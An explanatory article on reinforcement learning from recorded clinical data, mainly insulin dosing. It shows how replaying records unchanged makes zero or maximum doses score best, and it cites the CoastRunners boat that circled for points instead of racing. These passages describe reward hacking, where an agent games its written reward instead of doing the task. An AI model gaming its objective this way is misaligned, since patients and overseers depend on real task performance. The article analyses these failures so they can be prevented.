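# Reward hacking on recorded data: reinforcement learning where actions do not change what is observed

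## Training on recorded data: the terms and the four set-ups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximises a numerical score. It usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its decisions according to what it observes and the score it receives. Trial and error with real patients or road traffic can hurt people, so researchers often train programs on recordings instead, such as hospital records or sensor logs. A recording shows what happened after the decisions people actually made, but not what would have happened after different ones. If the training software plays the recording back unchanged, the program's decisions have no effect on what it observes next, and its score can rise for reasons unrelated to doing the task well. In a drug-dosing system trained this way, a small penalty for using the drug is enough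 to make giving almost none of it the best-scoring choice.

### The basic terms, with insulin dosing as the example

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must dose themselves with it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which leads to chronic complications, and too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a reinforcement-learning system to choose the doses for simulated patients. Their design has all the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The *agent* is the dosing program, and the *environment* it acts on is a simulated patient wearing a glucose sensor. Every five minutes the agent receives an *observation*, which contains the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, and picks an *action*,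 the size of the next dose. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

*OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper behind a popular toolkit for reinforcement learning experiments, describes an environment with a "reset" function, which returns the first observation, and a "step" function, which takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. The step function does not have to use the action to produce the next observation, so a programmer can make it return recorded observations without changing the agent's code.

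Fox and colleagues used as their reward the negative of the Magni risk function, a formula that turns a glucose reading into a measure of clinical danger. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, used the same function and wrote it as

risk(g) = 10 · [3.5506 · ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where g is the reading in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk is zero near 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280, so a drop of about 70 below the ideal costs as much as a rise of about 140 above it. Other designers put more into the reward. The one in *Privacy-Preserving Glycemic Management in Type 1 Diabetes* balances glucose control against insulin efficiency and safety. A glucose term depends on what the patient's body does, whereas a term for insulin use depends directly on the agent's own action, and on recorded data that difference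 matters a great deal.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Fox and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward one hour away counts for about 89% of its full value, and a reward one day away for about 6%. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

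That search works on the reward as the designer wrote it, which may not be what the designer wanted. *Reward hacking* means that a policy scores well on the written reward while doing badly on the intended task. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the classic example, an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the points for hitting targets changed the optimal policy, so the agent learned the wrong behaviour even though its learning worked well.

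A similar problem can arise in glucose control. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a risk as the reward, which is never above zero, and realised that an agent could raise its return by ending the episode early. An episode ended when the patient's glucose reached an extreme level, so they added a penalty of 100,000 for that outcome. The boat and the simulated patient are both *responsive environments*, meaning that the next observation depends on the agent's action, so the agent can steer towards states with higher reward.

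### Why researchers train on recordings

An agent that learns by trial and error makes errors for a long time at first. Emerson and colleagues reviewed the training requirements of earlier glucose agents and found that one had used 7,000 simulated days, more than 19 years, for a personalised policy, and another had used 1,530. They write that giving an algorithm control of a real patient for years with no guarantee of safety would be unethical. Beyond diabetes, *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where interaction is expensive, slow or unsafe. The doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that existing data can be preferable even where live interaction is feasible, because a policy in a complex domain needs large datasets to generalise.

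A good simulator would remove most of the difficulty, but few fields have one. Fox and colleagues point out that glucose control is an exception. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, models 30 virtual patients and how each responds to meals and insulin. But according to Emerson and colleagues, almost no glucose simulator can represent exercise, stress or illness, all of which affect a real person's glucose level.

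Recorded data is far easier to obtain than data from new trials. For *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) extracted 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients from an existing hospital database. They also note that prospective trials of dosing algorithms are scarce because of ethical and practical barriers, so most of what researchers conclude about these algorithms is based on recorded data.

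### Four set-ups that share the word "offline"

This work is usually called *offline reinforcement learning*, which strictly means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged observations, actions, rewards and next observations, with no further data collection. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "offline" to avoid confusion with "off-policy", which describes any algorithm that can learn from another policy's data, even if it keeps collecting its own.

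In practice, the term "offline" is used more loosely than it is defined. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of decision support in type 1 diabetes, trained "offline" algorithms on transitions that were first generated by running episodes in its training environment. In finance, the reverse happens. Every work surveyed in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) used an online algorithm, which is designed to interact with its environment, but for many of them that environment was a replayed price history. A reader who knows only that a system learned "offline", or from historical data, therefore knows little about how it learned. It is more informative to ask what happens in training when the agent picks a dose that the clinician did not give.

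In an invented hospital record, a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the clinician gives 2 units of insulin, and an hour later the glucose is 180. An agent training on this record reaches the same moment and picks 5 units.

In a *replayed record*, the environment returns the next recorded observation whatever the agent does. An ordinary online algorithm stepping through the patient's history gives 5 units of insulin and receives a glucose reading of 180. It would have received the same reading after no insulin or 50 units, and the glucose part of its reward would still have been about −3.5. The software reports no error, because the step function has received a dose and returned a reading. The algorithm then treats 180 as the result of its 5 units, although the reading followed the clinician's dose of 2 units.

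In *offline learning from logged actions*, the dataset pairs the *logged action*, here the 2 units that the clinician actually gave, with the reading that followed. The agent has no environment to query, so its preference for 5 units produces no new observation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the consequences of actions not taken are unknown and that the learner cannot test its guesses by trying them. It has to estimate the effect of 5 units from other patients in a similar condition who received about that much. How well this works depends on the *behaviour policy*, the usually unknown rule that produced the logged actions. If no clinician ever gave 5 units in such a state, the estimate is extrapolation. Emerson and colleagues chose three algorithms that discourage actions absent from the data, each in a different way.

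Frost and Harris built their dataset for this kind of learning. They treat every glucose measurement as a decision point and check whether the clinician kept, stopped or changed the infusion, from five minutes before the measurement to at most thirty minutes after. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* is similar, with the hourly insulin dose as the action.

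A *simulator learned from data* gives the agent something to interact with again. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the next reading from earlier readings and doses, and the agent then practises on the model. After a dose of 5 units, the model might predict a reading of 130. That prediction depends on the dose, but it is only as accurate as the model. Emerson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Li and co-workers that used this approach for patients recovering from diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The team learned a model of the patients' glucose dynamics, then trained an online algorithm on it to set a dose every three hours. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach for sepsis. The particular hazard is *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well because the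 simulated dynamics are wrong, even if the reward is correct.

In a *partly replayed environment*, the agent's own state responds to its actions while the rest follows the recording. The study *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* took the glucose entering the body and the intensity of exercise from recorded data and let the agent set the insulin rate. If the agent gives 5 units of insulin, the computed glucose level falls further than it did in the record, while food and exercise stay as recorded. This can cause errors that are easy to miss, because a real person whose glucose dropped too far would eat something, and the recording doesn't include that food.

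The finance review states exactly when replay of this sort is sound. Split the state into a part x and a part z. The part x must be *exogenous*, meaning that the agent's actions do not influence it:

P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

The part z may depend on the action, but only through a known function, zₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). If both conditions hold, a researcher can take x from the recording, compute z, and correctly test a policy that behaves quite differently from whoever made the recording. A small investor nearly meets the conditions, with share prices in x and the investor's holdings, which follow from simple accounting, in z. A fund selling a very large block of shares does not meet them, because its orders move the price. The review found that many papers on such sales ignored this effect when they trained or tested on historical data.

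In a fully replayed record, everything the agent observes is in x. That cannot be right for glucose under insulin treatment, since the purpose of insulin is to change glucose.

| Set-up | What follows when the agent picks 5 units and the clinician gave 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed record | The recorded reading, 180, as after any other dose | The dose has no effect on what the agent observes |
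| Offline learning from logged actions | No new observation; the log holds only the outcome of 2 units | The effect of 5 units is an estimate from other cases |
| Simulator learned from data | The model's prediction for 5 units | The model may be wrong |
| Partly replayed environment | A computed glucose level, with food and exercise as recorded | The recorded part might have changed too, and the computed part may be wrong |

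Projects that use the same dataset can belong to different rows. OhioT1DM, which contains eight weeks of glucose, insulin and activity data from each of twelve people with type 1 diabetes, supplied the recorded inputs for the partly replayed artificial pancreas. Emerson and colleagues cite another group that used it for offline learning of hourly insulin doses. Telling such projects apart requires checking the training code, because only the code shows what happens when a dose changes.

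### Two misleading terms

Many algorithms use *experience replay*: they store the agent's own past transitions in a memory, the replay buffer, and learn from them repeatedly. This is different from replaying a record, despite the similar name. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, gave their dosing agent a buffer of 5,000 transitions, and Fox and colleagues also used a replay buffer. Experience replay is harmless in a responsive environment, because each stored observation followed from the stored action. An agent that steps through a replayed record can also use experience replay, but its buffer then pairs the agent's doses with readings that the clinician's doses helped to produce.

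The other term is *open loop*. In control engineering, an open-loop controller works without feedback, like a pump that delivers insulin on a fixed timetable without measuring the patient's glucose. A closed-loop system uses feedback. In the devices that Emerson and colleagues describe, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm sets the dose, a pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats. In a related sense, Taku and colleagues call reinforcement-learning problems "inherently closed-loop" because the agent's actions affect what it observes next.

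In a closed loop, the controller reads the patient's glucose, and its doses change that glucose. The engineer's open-loop controller doses without reading the patient's glucose. A replayed record is instead an open-loop *environment*, in which the agent reads every new glucose value and may adjust its dose, but the dose has no effect on later values. A policy trained on such a record can still run inside a closed-loop insulin pump, but its doses would not affect anyone's glucose until a patient wore the pump.

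## Why the best policy on a replayed record gives almost no drug

A dosing agent can raise its return by improving glucose readings or by increasing the part of the reward that depends directly on its dose. On a replayed record, the readings are fixed in advance, so the dose can only change the second part. If that part is a penalty for using the drug, the best policy gives none.

Designers have good reasons to penalize the dose. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, wrote a reward for insulin dosing that adds 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the dose. They wanted good glucose control with as little insulin as possible, partly to avoid insulin resistance, in which a person stops responding to small doses. Their simulated patient responded to insulin,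 so the agent had to weigh the penalty against the benefit of better control. On a recording, doses don't change the glucose readings, so the agent can raise its reward under the same formula only by giving less insulin.

### How the return splits into one-step problems

Let o stand for everything the agent has observed so far, a for the dose it gives now, and o′ for what it will have observed one step later. In a replayed record,

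P(o′ | o, a) = P(o′ | o)

Readings may still depend on earlier readings, since high glucose tends to follow high glucose, but the agent's dose drops out of the formula.

The value of giving dose a now and acting as well as possible afterwards is

Q(o, a) = E[r | o, a] + γ · E[V(o′) | o, a]

where r is the immediate reward and V(o′) is the best expected return from the next step onwards. Because o′ does not depend on a, the last term is the same number for every dose. The best dose is therefore the one with the highest expected immediate reward. This holds at every step, so the problem of dosing a patient over a whole day breaks up into separate one-step problems.

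*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) contains the same derivation for an app that sends people messages to improve their toothbrushing. The app should send a message if the expected immediate gain exceeds η, the future value it loses by sending one. If messages do not affect the next state, η is zero and only the immediate gain matters.

A problem of this kind is a *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, acts and collects a reward, but its action does not affect the next situation. In the causal diagrams in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a contextual bandit lacks the arrow from the action to the next state that an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem has. A standard example, which *Reinforcement Learning* also uses, is choosing an advertisement for a web page. The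 choice affects whether the user clicks, but not which page comes next.

A replayed record lacks even that immediate effect, because the glucose part of the immediate reward also comes from the recording. Suppose the reward is

r = g(next reading) − c(dose)

where g scores the reading and c is the cost of the drug, with c(0) = 0 and c positive for every other dose. The expected return is then

E[G] = E[Σ γᵗ g(readingₜ₊₁)] − E[Σ γᵗ c(doseₜ)]

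The glucose sum contains only recorded readings, so it is the same for every policy. The total drug penalty cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only if the agent never gives the drug. Zero dosing is therefore the single best policy for any positive penalty, whether it is one point per unit or one millionth of a point. The best dose is zero whether the patient's glucose is 400 mg/dL or 100. If there is no penalty for the drug, all policies tie, and other reward formulas can favour other doses.

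*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves a more general result. If a reward is the sum of a part that actions can influence and a part that they cannot, any policy that is best for the first part is also best for the whole. In the dosing case, the drug cost is the only part that actions can influence.

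The toothbrushing study helps explain why a tiny penalty is enough. Its designers included a penalty for sending messages in the reward, because too many messages make people less responsive to later ones. The best choice is then to send a message only if the expected improvement in brushing exceeds the penalty. On a replayed record, the apparent benefit of any dose is exactly zero, so even a tiny penalty outweighs it. The toothbrushing researchers avoided this problem because they had no recordings of how people brushed after a message, so they added an estimated effect of messages for each simulated user. If they had replayed the recordings unchanged, any positive penalty would have made sending no messages the best policy.

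### A worked example with four readings

The numbers in this toy example are invented. A patient's glucose starts at 200 mg/dL, and a clinician gives insulin four times. The reward at each step is

r = −|next reading − 120| / 100 − 0.02 × units given

and the return is the plain sum of the four rewards, without discounting. The last column of the table gives the readings that would have followed without any insulin, if each unit really lowers every later reading by 10 mg/dL.

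| Step | Clinician's dose (units) | Recorded next reading | Glucose part of the reward | Next reading with no insulin, if insulin works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 220 | −1.00 | 240 |
| 2 | 4 | 240 | −1.20 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | −0.80 | 300 |
| 4 | 2 | 160 | −0.40 | 280 |

On the replayed record, the glucose terms of the reward add up to −3.40 for any policy. The clinician gave 12 units of the drug, which carries a penalty of 0.24, for a total of −3.64. An agent that gives none scores higher, at −3.40.

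In the responsive version, leaving out the clinician's insulin raises the first reading by 20, the second by 60, the third by 100 and the fourth by 120. Zero dosing now scores −6.40, far below the clinician's −3.64. An agent that knew in advance how glucose would move could score −0.56 by giving 12 units at the first step, 6 at the second and none after that, which would produce readings of 120, 120, 120 and 100.

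| Policy | Total insulin (units) | Score on the replayed record | Score if insulin works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insulin | 0 | −3.40 | −6.40 |
| The clinician's doses | 12 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| 12 units, then 6, then none | 18 | −3.76 | −0.56 |

Scoring the three policies on the record puts them in the reverse of the correct order, because the score depends only on how much insulin a policy uses, and the patient in this example needs more than the clinician gave.

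A large enough penalty on the drug would make zero dosing optimal even if insulin works. In the responsive version, one unit at the first step lowers four readings by 10 each. As long as those readings stay above 120, each reduction adds 0.10 to the glucose part of the reward, for a total of 0.40. A unit given later affects fewer readings and gains less. Zero dosing is therefore optimal only if the penalty is at least 0.40 per unit, twenty times the penalty in the example, whereas on the record any penalty above zero is enough.

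Real insulin wears off, so the toy example exaggerates how long a dose matters. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* simulates one person's recorded day with different amounts of lunchtime insulin. Less insulin raised glucose and more lowered it, but the differences had almost disappeared after dinner. A shorter effect would bring the threshold below 0.40, but the threshold would stay above zero as long as insulin had any useful effect.

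Basu and colleagues tested a similar reward in a setting where the patient does respond to the drug. The agent could choose whole-unit doses from 0 to 5. A standard algorithm that ignored insulin still active from earlier doses settled on a constant 1 unit, the smallest dose above zero. Basu and colleagues suggest that giving no insulin left glucose too high, while larger doses soon pushed it too low and also incurred larger penalties. The penalty for one unit was only 0.1 points, compared with the 10 points earned for a step in the target range. On a replayed record, the dose would not affect whether the agent earned those 10 points, so the penalty alone would determine the best dose.

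### False transitions

Reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from *transitions*, which link an observation and an action to the reward and observation that followed. A replay environment generates false transitions because it pairs the agent's dose with the reading that followed the clinician's dose. If the agent in the toy example tries 10 units at the first step, the algorithm learns that 10 units raised glucose from 200 to 220, although that dose would have lowered it to 140 if insulin works.

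A true transition pairs a dose with the outcome that followed it, as in the intensive-care dataset that Frost and Harris built. An algorithm can still draw wrong conclusions from such data.

In a replay environment, the agent's dose is unrelated to the next reading, given the earlier observations. An algorithm that learns correctly from these transitions will estimate that insulin has no effect. More training makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. In this respect, a replayed record is worse than a gap in the data. If a log contains no 10-unit dose, the outcome of that dose is unknown, but the replay environment returns a definite, incorrect outcome.

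It is easy to build an environment where actions do not change the observations by accident, because much reinforcement-learning software requires an environment of some kind. In *Offline reinforcement learning without environment*, a forum thread for users of the Ray software library, one user describes wrapping recorded data in a dummy environment. The user writes that this works, but that it takes artificial step and reset functions that return observations in the right format to satisfy the environment checker. An observation can pass that check even if the action did not affect it. The user would rather not use a dummy environment unless one can write a "meaningful step function".

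Some common ways of preparing medical data cause a milder form of the same error. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, studied the effects of averaging patient records into fixed windows, typically of four hours. They generated data by having an expert program treat simulated diabetes patients at irregular intervals, then averaged a copy of the data into windows. The averaging turned short bursts of insulin into gradual changes that never took place. In one case it moved an increase in insulin to before the meal that had prompted it. These "artificial decisions" had not caused the glucose readings paired with them in the data.

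Frost and colleagues tested their policies on simulated patients. Those trained on the original data did best, those trained on two-hour windows did worse, and those trained on four-hour windows did worse still. False pairing is probably only part of the explanation, because policies also fell short when trained on data that kept the real doses and readings but treated every ten-minute step as a new decision. The experiment did not test a fully replayed record, in which the dose has no link to the outcome, since the windows only blurred that link. It does show that errors in the link can harm a policy when it treats patients who respond to its doses.

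Finding out what another dose would have done requires a model of the patient. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes a tool for this called ReplayBG, which fits a physiological model to a person's recorded meals, insulin and glucose. It then uses the model to compute the glucose that a different dose would have produced, rather than replaying the old readings unchanged as its name might suggest.

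### What Q-learning does

*Q-learning* is a family of algorithms that estimate the value Q(o, a) of each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action it took towards

r + γ · max Q(o′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next step. On a replayed record, the expected value of this target is

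E[g(next reading)] − c(a) + γ · E[max Q(o′, a′)]

Only the penalty c(a) differs between doses. In the toy example, the value of giving nothing exceeds the value of giving 5 units by 0.10, which is the penalty for 5 units. The difference is 0.10 whether γ is 0 or 0.99, because the discounted future reward is the same for both doses and cancels out. Raising the discount factor to make the agent account for the long-term harm of high glucose therefore does not change the best policy.

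The discount factor can still affect how hard the best policy is to find. If a very long record has the toy example's average glucose penalty of 0.85 per step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the part of the value that all actions share is about −85. Each unit of insulin changes the value by 0.02. A 0.1% error in a neural network's estimates is therefore about 0.085, slightly more than the 0.08 difference between giving no insulin and giving 4 units.

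Differences between patients add to the difficulty. If the agent happens to give 5 units to a patient whose recorded glucose then falls, and nothing to a similar patient whose glucose then rises, 5 units will look better until the agent has tried both doses often enough for the recorded outcomes to average out. According to Dietterich and colleagues, Q-learning needs a very small learning rate when the reward varies in ways the agent can't control, so each new experience can change the estimates only slightly.

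### What policy-gradient methods do

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy gives each possible dose a probability, and the algorithm raises the probability of doses that high returns followed and lowers that of doses that low returns followed. The update for one step is proportional to

∇ log π(a | o) × (return from this step onwards)

where π(a | o) is the probability of dose a, and ∇ denotes the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases the quantity after it fastest.

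On a replayed record, the return consists of a recorded part B, which depends only on the readings, and the costs of the agent's doses. Averaged over the doses the agent might choose, the contribution of B is

B × Σₐ π(a | o) ∇ log π(a | o) = B × ∇ Σₐ π(a | o) = B × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all doses add up to 1, so the policy cannot make every dose more likely at once. B is the same for every dose, so its effects on their probabilities cancel out. The penalties for the agent's future doses cancel for the same reason, as long as the current dose does not affect what the agent observes later. Only the penalty for the current dose remains, and it pushes the policy towards smaller doses.

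The cancellation holds on average but not in individual episodes. If a recorded patient eats a large meal just after the agent gives 5 units, the return is poor and the update makes 5 units less likely, although the dose had nothing to do with the meal. In another episode glucose happens to fall, and the update makes the same dose more likely. The recorded outcomes make training noisier but do not bias it.

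Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, proved this cancellation for any quantity that depends only on the observation and on outside inputs that the agent cannot influence. They also gave an example in which noise from such inputs hinders learning. An agent sends each computing job to one of two servers, and the best policy is to choose the shorter queue. A standard policy-gradient algorithm had trouble learning this, because a burst of large jobs lowered the return after good and bad choices alike. Mao and colleagues then subtracted from each return the return expected given the jobs that actually arrived. This reduced the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%.

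The agent in that example had real influence over the queues, so removing the noise revealed a useful signal. On a replayed record, the same correction would remove the glucose readings and leave only the penalty for giving the drug. A technically better training method would therefore lead the agent to zero dosing sooner.

### Why the learned dose is near zero rather than zero

The derivation identifies the best policy, but a training run may not reach it. One reason is that agents explore, which means they deliberately try actions that do not currently look best. An agent that chooses among 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units at random in 10% of steps and gives nothing in the rest will give 0.25 units per step on average. Some systems keep exploring when they are in use. In simulations, the toothbrushing app kept the probability of sending a message between 0.1 and 0.9 because the researchers wanted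 data they could analyse after a study. Even if the app had learned that messages were useless, it would have sent one at a tenth of the opportunities.

Some algorithms also receive a bonus for *entropy*, that is, for keeping their choices varied. Fox and colleagues used one of these, soft actor-critic, which adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward at each step. On a replayed record with a cost of c per unit, the best policy under this objective gives dose a with probability proportional to

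exp(−c · a / α)

With no upper limit on the dose, the average dose is α/c. At the toy example's penalty of 0.02 per unit, the average is half a unit when α is 0.01 and 5 units when α is 0.1, compared with the clinician's average of 3. So when the drug penalty is small compared with the entropy bonus, the agent can still give substantial doses at random, even though giving no drug has the highest return on the original reward.

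The allowed range of doses also affects how close the policy gets to zero. Many policies squeeze the network's output into a fixed range. If that range starts at zero, the output can approach zero but never reach it. If the smallest permitted dose is above zero, the policy settles near that minimum. Fox and colleagues chose a range that runs from negative to positive and treated every negative value as no insulin. When they tested their policies, they used the average action instead of a random sample. A policy with that design could give exactly zero on a replayed record.

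Finally, training may stop too early. A smaller drug cost weakens the push towards zero, while the noise from the recorded readings stays the same. Dietterich and colleagues give a bound on the number of trial episodes that suffices to estimate a policy's return within a given error, and the bound grows with the inverse square of that error. Halving the drug cost halves the difference between the returns of two dosing policies, so by this bound it takes four times as many episodes to tell them apart. If the cost is very small, a short training run may end with doses that depend mostly on the starting settings and chance. A researcher can avoid the noise by running both policies on the same recorded patients, because the glucose parts of their returns are then identical and cancel.

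### When the agent observes its own past doses

The separation into one-step problems assumes that nothing in the next observation depends on the agent's dose. But many dosing agents observe more than glucose. Fox and colleagues included recent insulin doses, and Basu and colleagues gave one of their agents an estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses. These additions make sense because insulin acts for hours, and the current glucose reading does not show how much is still active.

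The effect of adding past doses to the observation depends on whether the environment returns the clinician's doses or the agent's. If it returns the clinician's, the agent still cannot influence what it observes, so the derivation holds and the best policy still gives almost no drug. That policy may behave unpredictably with a real patient, because the dose history would then contain its own small doses instead of the clinician's.

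If the environment returns the agent's own doses, the loop is partly closed, because the next observation depends on the action even though its glucose readings do not. Zero dosing remains the best policy for the reward g(next reading) − c(dose), because the glucose sum is the same for every policy and the sum of dose penalties is lowest at zero. This can change if the reward also depends on the dose history. Suppose a designer subtracts points whenever the estimated active insulin falls below a set level. A dose then affects rewards several steps later, so the discount factor matters again, and the agent may learn to give insulin regularly if this avoids a larger penalty than the doses incur. The doses would keep the insulin estimate above the set level without affecting the patient's recorded glucose.

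## How other reward formulas go wrong on a replayed record

Zero dosing is the best policy on a replayed record only if the reward penalizes giving the drug. Other formulas lead to maximum doses, constant doses or a copy of the clinician's doses. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) points out that most classical problems in reinforcement learning come with a fixed reward, but the designer of a glucose controller can choose any reward function.

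If the dose does not affect what the agent observes next, doses differ only in the reward the formula gives them, so the best dose is the one with the highest expected immediate reward.

The toy record from the previous section can be used to compare several reward formulas. Glucose starts at 200 mg/dL and then reads 220, 240, 200 and 160, while the clinician gives 2, 4, 4 and 2 units of insulin. Suppose the agent can give at most 5 units per step.

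### No term for the dose

Many rewards depend only on the patient's condition. The basic reward that Taku and colleagues used gives a bonus for glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and a penalty outside that range. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* used −((g − 120)/120)² for readings between 80 and 180, and −10 for any other reading. On the toy record, that formula adds up to −30.11 whatever the agent gives, so every policy is optimal.

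The doses then depend on details that have nothing to do with medicine. In Q-learning, the true values of all doses are equal, so which estimate is highest depends on the random starting weights and the noise in training. In a policy-gradient method, the updates average zero, so the policy drifts randomly from its starting point. Adding an entropy bonus favours choosing all doses equally often. With whole-unit doses from 0 to 5, the agent would give each dose a sixth of the time, for an average of 2.5 units. The clinician's average was 3, so a researcher who checked only the average dose might not notice the problem.

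The artificial pancreas study also capped the insulin rate at 90 milliunits per minute, to avoid hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) from an overdose. Glucose in that study responded to insulin. On a fully replayed record, where it would not, only a cap like this would keep the agent from very large doses.

Adding terms to the reward doesn't break the tie between policies if those terms also depend only on the readings. Taku and colleagues tested a penalty for rapid changes in glucose, which on a replayed record would lower every policy's reward by the same amount. *medR* (2026) rewards improvement instead of stability, because simpler rewards had favoured keeping patients stable without making them better. On a replayed record, neither kind of reward would change the preferred dose.

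The same kind of reward can be informative if the data pair it with the dose that was actually given. In *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients*, Jeter, Lehman and colleagues built a reward from organ-failure scores, blood pressure and urine output, with no term for the fluids or drugs given. They trained on the logged treatment of 5,366 patients. Each reward followed a dose that a clinician had given, so a good outcome was at least some evidence in favour of that dose.

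### Agreement with the clinician's dose

A designer who sees an agent stop giving insulin might add a reward for staying close to the logged dose d:

r = −L(a − d)² − c·a²

Here L is the weight on agreement and c the weight on the cost of the drug. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the best dose, a*:

a*(o) = L/(L + c) · E[d | o]

With L = 1 and c = 0.25, the agent gives 80% of the dose it expects from the clinician. If it can predict all four logged doses, it gives 1.6, 3.2, 3.2 and 1.6 units, so it imitates the clinician but undertreats the patient. If each unit of insulin lowers every later reading by 10 mg/dL, as the toy example assumes, the smaller doses would produce readings of 224, 252, 220 and 184. The score under the example's original reward would fall from the clinician's −3.64 to −4.19.

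The expected value in the formula can cause another error. Suppose half the clinicians give nothing to a certain kind of patient and the other half give 4 units. The expected dose is 2 units, and the agent gives 1.6, a dose no clinician chose.

The result also depends on the form of the two terms. A cost of k per unit, instead of a squared cost, lowers every dose by k/(2L), or to zero if the dose is smaller than that. If the agreement term is −L|a − d| and the cost is still k per unit, an agent that can predict the logged dose gives exactly that dose when k is below L, and nothing when k is above L. When k is close to L, a small change in either weight can therefore switch the best policy from copying the logged dose to giving no treatment.

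*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system trained partly to minimise the difference between its recommended insulin dose and the clinician's. The rest of the training used a model of the patient, learned from data, that predicted the next state from the dose. Training on that model could lead the policy to depart from the clinician's dose. In a replayed record, the next state is the same whatever dose the policy recommends, so all the useful information about treatment would come from the clinician's choices.

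### Dose multiplied by improvement

It may seem sensible to reward insulin when glucose falls, at least in a patient whose glucose is too high:

r = a · (current reading − next reading) / 100

On a replayed record, the highest-scoring policy gives the maximum dose whenever the agent predicts that the recorded glucose will fall, and nothing when it predicts a rise. In the toy record that means 0, 0, 5 and 5 units, which score 4.00, compared with 1.20 for the clinician's doses. The agent has to predict the fall at step 3 before any reading shows it. It could do this if its observations include the clinician's earlier doses, or if it has trained on the same record many times.

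In the toy example, glucose fell at steps 3 and 4 because of the clinician's insulin. Without any insulin it would have been 300 and then 280. The agent's doses earn reward for a fall that the clinician's doses produced.

This policy would be dangerous in a patient who responds to insulin. Suppose the agent takes over at step 3, after the clinician has given 6 units and glucose has reached 240. The agent gives 5 units, and the next reading is 190. Because falling glucose predicts a further fall, the agent gives 5 more, and the reading drops to 120. If the level without insulin stays at 280, the agent keeps responding to each fall with another dose, and two more doses bring glucose to 70 and then to 20, which could be fatal.

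The danger comes from multiplying the improvement by the dose. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) instead combines a bonus for improving vital signs, a penalty for abnormal values and a penalty for each treatment. Its synthetic patients responded to five possible treatments. On a replayed record, only the treatment penalty would differ among the five, so the agent would always choose the treatment with the smallest penalty.

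Another formula pays a reward only when the patient improves. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored sedation and blood pressure, subtracted 0.02 times the dose, and set the whole reward to zero if the patient had not moved closer to the target range. On a replayed record, the expected reward would be

P(improvement | o) · (E[score | o, improvement] − 0.02·a)

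The dose lowers the expected reward whenever the patient might improve, so the best policy gives no drug. If the agent could be certain that the patient was about to get worse, the reward would be zero for every dose, and the agent might give any amount.

The penalty for a dose can also vary with the patient's condition. In *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023) multiplied the dose of propofol, an anaesthetic, by the relative distance of blood pressure from its target, and subtracted the result from the reward. They write that the agent should use propofol sparingly only when blood pressure is near the target. But in the formula as printed, the penalty per unit of propofol grows as blood pressure moves away from the target, and is zero at the target. With the same formula and a glucose target of 120,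 the penalty for a unit of insulin would be 0.67 at a reading of 200 and 1.00 at 240. On a replayed record, the agent would give no insulin at either reading, and at 120 all doses would earn the same reward.

### A dosing rule inside the reward

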